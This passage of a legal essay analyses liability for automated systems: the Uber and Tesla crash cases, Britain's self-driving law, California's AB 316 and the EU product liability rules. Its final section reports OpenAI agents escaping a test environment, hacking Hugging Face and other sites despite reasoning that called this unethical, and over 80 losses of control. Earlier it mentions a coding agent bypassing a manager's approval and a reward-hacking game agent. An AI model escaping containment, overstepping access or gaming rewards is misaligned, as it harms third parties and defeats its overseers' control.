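Prosecutors cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings. Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney wrote in a one-page letter that, after a very thorough review, her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but she gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

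In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually.

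Her lawyers also said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read Uber's staff messages on a work phone. If so, Uber's messages had helped to distract her. But she had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's data showed that she was not. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which account was true.

Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. But Vasquez was the only one to receive a criminal punishment.

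### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when it fails, even if nobody planned it that way. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began.

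Public blame in Tempe followed a similar course, with headlines shifting from Uber to the driver within days, according to MIT Technology Review. It is less clear whether Vasquez had only limited control, because she had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, while the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand bad instruments. A supervisor who agrees to watch a machine and then looks at a phone can be truly at fault, and the NTSB described one 26-second glance earlier in the trip as deliberate. Drivers can also override a system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found a Tesla driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

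The best argument for Vasquez is that people are very bad at supervising automated systems. The NTSB cites decades of research on "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. The more reliable the system, the worse its supervisors become at noticing a failure. Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis of complacency when it named her as the cause. The contradiction is smaller than Visual Expert suggests, because complacency explains why a bored driver's attention wanders but is a weaker excuse for starting a television show.

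Vasquez and Uber may well both have been seriously at fault. She decided whether to look at the road, while Uber decided that she would be alone, that the software would wait for her before braking, and that hardly anyone would check on her. One defendant's criminal guilt does not reduce another's, so a strong case against Vasquez was no reason to drop the case against Uber. Elish's idea is most useful here as a criticism of how prosecutors treated Uber, and it does not show that Vasquez was innocent.

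### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that can steer and control the car's speed but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

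Tesla blamed McGee, saying he had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Blaming the driver had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But that driver was also the one suing, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car.

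The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective because it lacked geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and better automatic braking that would react to obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. The brief's point is fair for braking, because a car that reacts to objects beside the road may also stop for no reason and cause a crash behind it. The point is weaker for the camera and geofencing, because General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017, and a camera would have addressed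 the inattention that Tesla blamed.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, that part of the case depended on whether Tesla's marketing had suggested that Autopilot could do more than it safely could.

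McGee fits Elish's description less well than Vasquez does, because he was pressing the accelerator himself and so had more control. Blaming him still moved about $86 million of the compensation away from Tesla, even though the company lost. This is consistent with the surveys in which people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages concern Tesla's own conduct, and McGee's carelessness did not make Tesla's marketing more accurate. The size of the award is easier to attack. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according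 to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million, and blaming the driver would reduce the punitive damages as well as the compensation Tesla owes.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

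### When a person's check is only nominal

The person supervising Uber's car was an employee, while the person supervising Tesla's was a customer. Blaming an employee may help a company with prosecutors and newspapers, but it rarely reduces what the company owes. Blaming a customer can greatly reduce that amount. The garden-centre chain is therefore in Uber's position if it blames its manager, while a vendor whose terms require customers to review everything its agent does is in Tesla's position.

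A check is nominal if a careful person in the same position could not have caught the mistake. A careful person in Vasquez's position could have caught it, with only a few seconds to spare, but one in the manager's position probably could not. If comparing one change with the delivery schedule takes two minutes, checking the batch of sixty takes two hours. A retailer that expects managers to approve such a batch in a minute has accepted that most errors will get through.

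More time for reviews would not solve the problem of complacency. If the agent makes one harmful mistake in every 10,000 changes, a manager who reviews sixty each working day will see one about every eight months. Uber's experience suggests testing whether supervisors are still paying attention, for example by inserting a few deliberate errors. After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee and installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

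Companies also tend to hold the evidence that a human check was nominal. Uber had video of its drivers, and approval software can record how long each decision took. If the retailer's records showed hundreds of batches each approved in under a minute, it could hardly claim in court that it had relied on careful human review.

### A responsible company, named in advance

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity", probably the maker of the car or its software, must have a good reputation and sound finances. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Hiding safety information from them is a crime, and senior managers can also face prosecution for it.

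The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and must take over if the car signals them to, but the car has to give enough warning and remain safe if nobody responds. The immunity normally lasts until the person takes control or the warning period runs out. It covers criminal offences. Compensation is dealt with by a separate 2018 law, under which the car's insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

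Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity. The Act treats a car as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it and be ready to step in immediately, and both of them were supposed to do that. The law therefore does little for people who supervise less capable systems, although it restricts marketing that could make drivers think such a system is self-driving. The immunity is also untested, because the government does not plan to bring the full scheme into force until the second half of 2027.

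### Could the scheme work in an office?

A vendor would first have to show that its AI agent could do a job safely without human supervision. Britain requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators could perhaps write a similar standard for a narrow task, such as cancelling orders below $10,000, and test agents against it. They would struggle to do so for a general assistant that attempts whatever its user asks.

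The named company would also need enough control to deserve the responsibility. A carmaker chooses the brakes, the sensors and the software, but an office agent's behaviour depends heavily on the tools and permissions its deployer provides. An authorisation would therefore have to cover a particular setup and lapse if the deployer changed it. Alternatively, the law could make the vendor responsible for the agent's behaviour and the deployer responsible for its access. The British Act does something similar for cars with no user-in-charge, which need a licensed operator as well as an authorised entity.

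Instructions are a further difficulty, because the clerk's request to clear out duplicate orders helped determine which orders the agent cancelled, whereas someone who gives a self-driving car a destination has no influence on whether it stops at a red light. The law would have to protect a clerk who gave an ordinary, slightly vague instruction without also protecting one who asked for something dishonest.

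Handing control back to a person should be easier in an office than on a motorway, because most cancellations can wait until morning. But the agent would have to wait for the person to respond. The coding agent in the Singapore group's example would fail this requirement, because it bypassed an absent manager's approval.

Immunity from prosecution would do little for a purchasing manager, who is much more likely to lose a job than to face criminal charges. A closer equivalent would be a rule against dismissing or disciplining people for errors they had no fair chance to catch. The pottery would need a guarantee that someone could pay. British drivers must have insurance, but businesses have no general duty to insure the AI agents they use.

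## California's ban on blaming the AI, and Europe's new product liability rules

Britain's scheme settles in advance which company is responsible for a self-driving car. California's much shorter law covers every kind of AI. It doesn't specify which company is responsible, but since 1 January 2026 it has stopped defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability rules will make it easier for injured people to prove claims against software makers.

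### What AB 316 covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added one section, 1714.46, to the state's Civil Code. The section defines AI, bans one argument and lists the arguments that are still allowed.

The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. Legislative staff thought this included everything from search engines to the most advanced models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). The garden-centre chain's purchasing agent easily meets the definition.

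The ban applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Assemblymember Krell, the bill's author, added the word "modified" to the bill in April 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025). Without it, a vendor that had adapted another company's model might have claimed that it had neither developed nor used the AI. The law firm Baker Botts reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, which in the pottery's case means the developer, the vendor and the retailer (*California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*).

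California's ban apparently doesn't cover a company that only deals with somebody else's AI. Railway, for example, only carried out the deletion command that PocketOS's agent sent. It had not developed, modified or used the agent, so if one of the car-rental firms sued Railway in California, Railway could apparently still argue that the agent had acted on its own. That seems fair, since the rental firm could still question Railway's own safeguards.

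Defendants the section covers may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

### Banning an argument that nobody had won with

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomous-AI defence, and their only example of an attempt was Air Canada (Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025)). Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee called the defence "theoretical" and doubted that it would work. Krell's stated concern was AI that had coaxed children into harming themselves (Office of Assemblymember Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

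The legislature was mostly worried about future problems. The privacy committee's staff described a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, ramming other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. They expected courts to struggle as such behaviour spread from games to products. They also wondered whether the owner of a "rogue" AI would claim that the AI had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes claim about employees.

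A defendant who wanted to blame the AI would probably rely on the doctrine of intervening cause, which can free a careless defendant from liability if an independent force breaks the causal chain between its carelessness and the harm. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates the problem with a company that sells navigation software for driverless cars without testing how it handles construction zones. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates instead of stopping, and the car injures a pedestrian. The company might say that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. AB 316 bars this argument, so the pedestrian wins if she proves that the design or testing was careless and led to her injury. The company can still argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

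The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor of the bill, compared the defence to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog. In its *Request for Signature* (2025), the institute pointed out that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so a victim who could blame only the AI would collect nothing. It also predicted that the bill would lead to fewer motions and appeals. But the Senate Appropriations Committee feared that more people would sue once defendants had one fewer argument, and that each day in court would cost about $10,500 in staff time. If no defendant has ever won with the argument, both effects are probably small.

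TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability, because it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the legislature was limiting what defendants could argue before deciding when plaintiffs could sue. That complaint is accurate but weak, since the ban is compatible with almost any rule the legislature might later adopt on when plaintiffs can sue.

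By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a stronger objection. They accepted the bill's aim but warned that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or someone else's fault. The bill did not yet list any permitted arguments. The Senate committee's staff replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could respond with relevant evidence. The Senate added this to the bill on 2 September. The institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition, and both houses passed the final version with no votes against it.

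### "No one could have foreseen this"

Suppose the pottery sues the garden-centre chain in California for negligence, and the court is willing to hear a claim for purely financial loss. AB 316 would sort the chain's arguments roughly as follows:

| The chain's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided on its own to cancel the orders, so the chain did not cause the loss | Barred |
| Nothing in two years of testing and use suggested that the agent would cancel live orders | Open (foreseeability) |
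| The pottery's kiln broke that week, so it would have lost the money anyway | Open (causation) |
| The vendor's approval screen hid the cancellations | Open (another company's fault) |

To argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellations, the chain will describe how the agent came to make them, which repeats much of the barred argument. A judge could allow this evidence and tell the jury to consider it only when deciding what a careful retailer should have expected. Jurors may still treat it as a reason to blame the AI. At least one of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors blamed the AI unprompted.

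However, unlike blaming the agent, the permitted argument that "we could not have known" requires the chain to discuss its own conduct. It invites questions about the chain's tests, the incidents it had read about and the access it gave the agent. For this reason, Baker Botts advises companies to keep testing records, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight. A retailer that never tested its agent can hardly argue that testing revealed no problem. The pottery would also reply that the chain needed to foresee only the type of harm.

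The California Assembly analysis describes the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably" as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but staff had written that sentence months earlier and left it in after the Senate expressly kept foreseeability open to argument. Plaintiffs will no doubt quote the analysis, but courts will probably follow the enacted text.

The enacted text is clumsy too. An affirmative defence is normally something the defendant has to prove, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. Causation and foreseeability are usually part of the plaintiff's own case, and the defendant only has to cast doubt on them. But the word "other" in "any other affirmative defense" may be useful. If the chain's only reason for calling the cancellations unforeseeable is that AI agents are autonomous, it is repeating the barred argument under a different name, and a court could reject it on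 that ground. If the chain relies on two years of clean test results, that is a different argument, and the court should hear it.

On this reading, AB 316 matters most when a company was careless, the harm was foreseeable and the company still hopes to blame the AI. The company would probably have lost that case even without the law. AB 316 does little for the victim of an unforeseeable harm, such as the hacked cloud company in the Singapore group's example. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. The first lawsuit to rely on the law, over OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, may show how judges interpret it.

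### Utah, Vermont and Texas

Utah had a similar rule earlier, but only for its consumer protection laws. From 1 May 2024, the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) barred a company accused of breaking one of those laws, such as an airline whose chatbot misled customers, from arguing in its defense that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". The state repealed that section a year later and moved the rule into a new chapter, the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

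Utah's rule looks stricter than California's because it doesn't list the arguments companies can still make, but it doesn't make up for missing proof in the state's case. If a consumer law applies only to companies that knew a statement was false, the state must presumably still prove that the company knew. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rule, and the 2024 act gave customers no right to sue under it, according to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill*. The definition of covered systems has also narrowed to those designed to simulate conversation with a consumer, so it would exclude an agent that silently cancels a supplier's orders.

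The Vermont General Assembly's *H.855* (2026), introduced by Representative Harvey, is a near-copy of AB 316. It uses the same three verbs but lists causation and foreseeability as kinds of evidence, which avoids California's awkward wording. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, instead concentrates on intentional misconduct, so it is poorly suited to an agent's unintentional errors.

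### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It requires each member state to change its own law to impose strict liability on the makers of defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

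Software now counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). So does a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the developer of the model inside a vendor's product.

Suppose the garden-centre chain starts selling an AI gardening agent under its own name in Germany. A vendor built the agent, which controls customers' sprinklers. After an update, the agent leaves one customer's sprinklers on all night and floods her cellar, ruining her furniture and a computer full of family photographs.

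The chain cannot escape liability by showing that the agent worked properly when the customer bought it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that makers are now also liable for defects that arise while they still control the product, including those caused by a failure to supply security updates. The customer can claim for the photographs as well as the furniture, because the Directive covers lost data.

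If she can show her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to make the chain disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The court can also order the chain to present this evidence in a form she can understand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that in many member states companies cannot withhold their communications with in-house lawyers. In California, by contrast, Workday's bias-testing data stayed privileged.

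She may not need the test results at all. Chambers' *Defective by Design* and Freeman and colleagues describe several shortcuts:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company refused to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
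| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Sprinklers that run all night are an obvious malfunction and a flood is a typical result, so the customer does not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The chain can rebut the presumptions, for example by proving that she set the timer herself. Her case would be harder if the agent had recommended slightly too much weedkiller, because that error is much less obvious. She might then need the presumption for excessive difficulty, and would have to persuade a judge that a defect was likely.

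### The same two arguments in Europe

The Directive has no section like AB 316, and it hardly needs one. The customer does not have to prove that the chain was at fault, so the chain would gain little by saying that the agent acted on its own. The European Union also wrote in the Directive's preamble that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

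In Europe, a maker can still argue that no one could have foreseen the problem. Under the development risk defence, it escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In California, by contrast, the plaintiff usually has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The European test is also harder for makers to meet, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what a reasonable company would have expected. Makers of AI agents may struggle with it, since everybody in the industry knows that agents misread instructions. They will presumably try to describe the defect as narrowly as possible, for instance as a fault that appears only with one brand of sprinkler valve.

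### Why California removed a defence and Europe eased the proof

In American civil cases, each side can usually demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before trial, and a jury may then decide who was at fault. This helps plaintiffs get evidence, but they still have reason to fear that a clever argument will win over the jury. In many European countries, claimants have traditionally had much less access to a company's documents. Strict liability gives them less reason to fear excuses about who acted, so their greater worry is being unable to show what was wrong with the software.

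Each law therefore addresses a weakness in its own legal system, but the European one probably helps claimants more. A ban on blaming ChatGPT would not have given Mark Walters the evidence of carelessness he lacked in his case against OpenAI. The pedestrian in the California example still has to find out which tests the company skipped.

However, the Directive applies to far fewer disputes than AB 316, which covers users as well as makers, and any kind of harm for which someone can bring a civil claim. The Directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes business data and property used only for business. The pottery is a company that lost money, so it gets nothing, and PocketOS would get nothing for its deleted database. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes, and the Directive does not cover such financial losses even when the customer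 is a private individual. It also does not apply to companies that only use an agent, as the garden-centre chain does when it orders pots.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. German consumers can rely on the new rules for apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament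 on 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

These delays matter because an injured person generally cannot use a directive against a private company until national law implements it. A customer with a flooded cellar in Vienna might have to rely on Austria's older law while a customer in Munich uses Germany's new law.

National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the Directive. Finland does not allow the development risk defence, whereas Germany, the Netherlands and at least seven others plan to keep it or have already done so. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this, because it generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules. Denmark wants to make distributors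 liable too, unless they can show they were not at fault.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Vendors update AI agents often, so the new rules may soon cover many existing products, particularly if courts treat a new underlying model as a substantial modification.

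### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims against careless companies, including those that only use AI. Once a victim had proved fault and harm, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Someone harmed because a business ran an agent carelessly must still rely on ordinary national rules of proof.

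In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that Act mainly sets rules for companies to build and use AI safely, and victims also need a way to get compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to divide responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain.

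## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: the lawsuits and the gap in criminal law

Van Sparrentak wanted liability rules that would also cover AI testing, and the first lawsuit to rely on California's ban arose from a test. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents, so it had no vendor or customer to blame, only the agents and its own staff.

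The attack began around 10 July and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### How OpenAI describes the attack

OpenAI acknowledged from the start that the agents were its own, unlike Aesthetify, which tried to treat its chatbot as a third party. But OpenAI's public statements mostly describe what the models did. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, on the company's effort "to understand and address misaligned model activity". A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developer wanted. Pusateri also called this a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The first statement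 attributes the conduct to the models, the second attributes the problem to the whole industry, and neither mentions a decision by anyone at OpenAI.

OpenAI's account of the test does describe such decisions. To measure how well its models could hack, the company ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous cyber activity. It may have had a good reason, because a test of hacking ability shows little if a filter blocks the hacking. But without the filters, the company depended on the closed environment to contain the agents. The agents' motive also came from the test, since they were apparently looking for data that would improve their scores. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), which the consumer group sent eight days after the announcement, stressed that the company had set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

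OpenAI's description probably helps it with the public, since Carro and Lagnado's participants were more lenient toward a user who had not asked for the hacking. But the participants blamed a developer heavily if it had ignored warning signs in testing, and both lawsuits accuse OpenAI of doing roughly that.

### A lawsuit by a group that nobody hacked

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said it would not sue for now. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that he asked policymakers to work on the legal framework instead. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this was apparently the first public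 case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which makes it a crime to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone to access it. The Act also allows civil claims, but only by the owner or lessee of the computer or data. Nobody hacked LASST, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead. This law treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition and lets people sue over a breach of another law even when that law gives them no claim.

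A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST's loss is staff time. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that explaining the attack to regulators, campaign groups and the public kept employees from their other projects for "dozens of hours". LASST had given three briefings. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar basis for a lawsuit in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. Staff at a doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that this could count as a loss as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI might answer that informing people about dangerous technology is already LASST's job.

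LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. It therefore cites AB 316, California's ban on blaming the AI, and argues that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm". The ban probably stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents' autonomy excuses the company. Its wording poses a small difficulty, because it refers to AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face directly but LASST only through the work that followed.

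A larger difficulty is that LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". If OpenAI says nobody there knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, it is denying that a violation took place rather than offering an excuse for one.

One of LASST's two possible answers is that the agents knew. The research nonprofit METR found in its independent report on the attack that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But a court would have to accept that text as evidence of knowledge, and then treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. The majority in *Quoine* refused to look for knowledge in a trading program and looked instead at what its programmer knew, although that program, unlike the agents, could not have described what it was doing.

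LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. American courts usually find wilful blindness when a defendant believed that something was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out.

LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and had taken control of an internal system in June. OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face started about three days later. If OpenAI's staff understood on 5 July that their agents had broken out, restarting the tests looks at least careless. But the restart doesn't show that anyone expected the agents to break into another company. A court would need OpenAI's emails and meeting notes to decide between carelessness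 and wilful blindness.

LASST also has a claim that may not require proof that OpenAI acted knowingly. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, and LASST argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This claim is vaguer than one based on the hacking law, but it fits the facts better because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and doesn't depend on who broke into which systems.

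### What an injunction would add

LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents. It does not ask for damages, which a private plaintiff cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. At first sight, the order would add little. OpenAI must already obey the hacking law, judges dislike orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, and "knowingly" would cause the same problem as before.

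The order could still have some effect. A company that violates an injunction is in contempt of court, and LASST could return to the same judge without filing a new lawsuit. OpenAI could also hardly claim that a second attack was a surprise after a court had ordered it to prevent one. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. The part of the request that seeks an order against unfair practices threatening serious harm to the public is more useful for that purpose, because it might cover how OpenAI tests its models.

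Pusateri called the attack "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit" (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). He gave no legal reasons in his statement. A legal defence would most obviously start with the questions about LASST's loss and OpenAI's knowledge.

### California's own lawsuit

The state does not have to show that it lost anything. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four nonprofits had used the same law four days earlier to ask for a freeze on the most advanced AI development at OpenAI and several rivals.

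A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. Older examples include smoke from a factory and an obstructed road. In 2017 a California appeal court greatly extended the idea when it upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid maker in 2021.

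To win on nuisance, Bonta needs to prove that OpenAI created a hazard and, if the court follows the lead paint case, that it knew about the hazard. He does not need to prove that OpenAI knew its agents were entering Hugging Face, which would be much harder. His public statement closely fits these requirements. He accused OpenAI of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

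The state will find it harder to show that a considerable number of people were affected, because Hugging Face is one company. It therefore describes a wider pattern. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Bonta also cites the risk of agents hacking the power grid or hospitals. Pusateri replies that most of the cases OpenAI has identified were low-severity, with little or no impact. A court could accept that and still find a nuisance, since courts can stop a dangerous activity before it injures many people. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the serious harm is.

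The claim that OpenAI misled the public avoids these problems. It concerns what OpenAI itself told people about safety, so whether the agents acted on their own doesn't matter.

### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and fast development before safety. His main evidence is that OpenAI told his office that in testing it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If it lost control that often, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the July attack.

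The dates of the 80 incidents matter more than their number, because only those before the July attack could have served as a warning, and some may have come later. Stanciuc lists three places where the state says something similar had happened earlier: RubyGems, a library of code for the Ruby programming language; DseWiki, a German site; and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The RubyGems attack took place in May and resembles the one on Hugging Face closely enough that a court would probably see the same type of harm, even if the agents used different methods.

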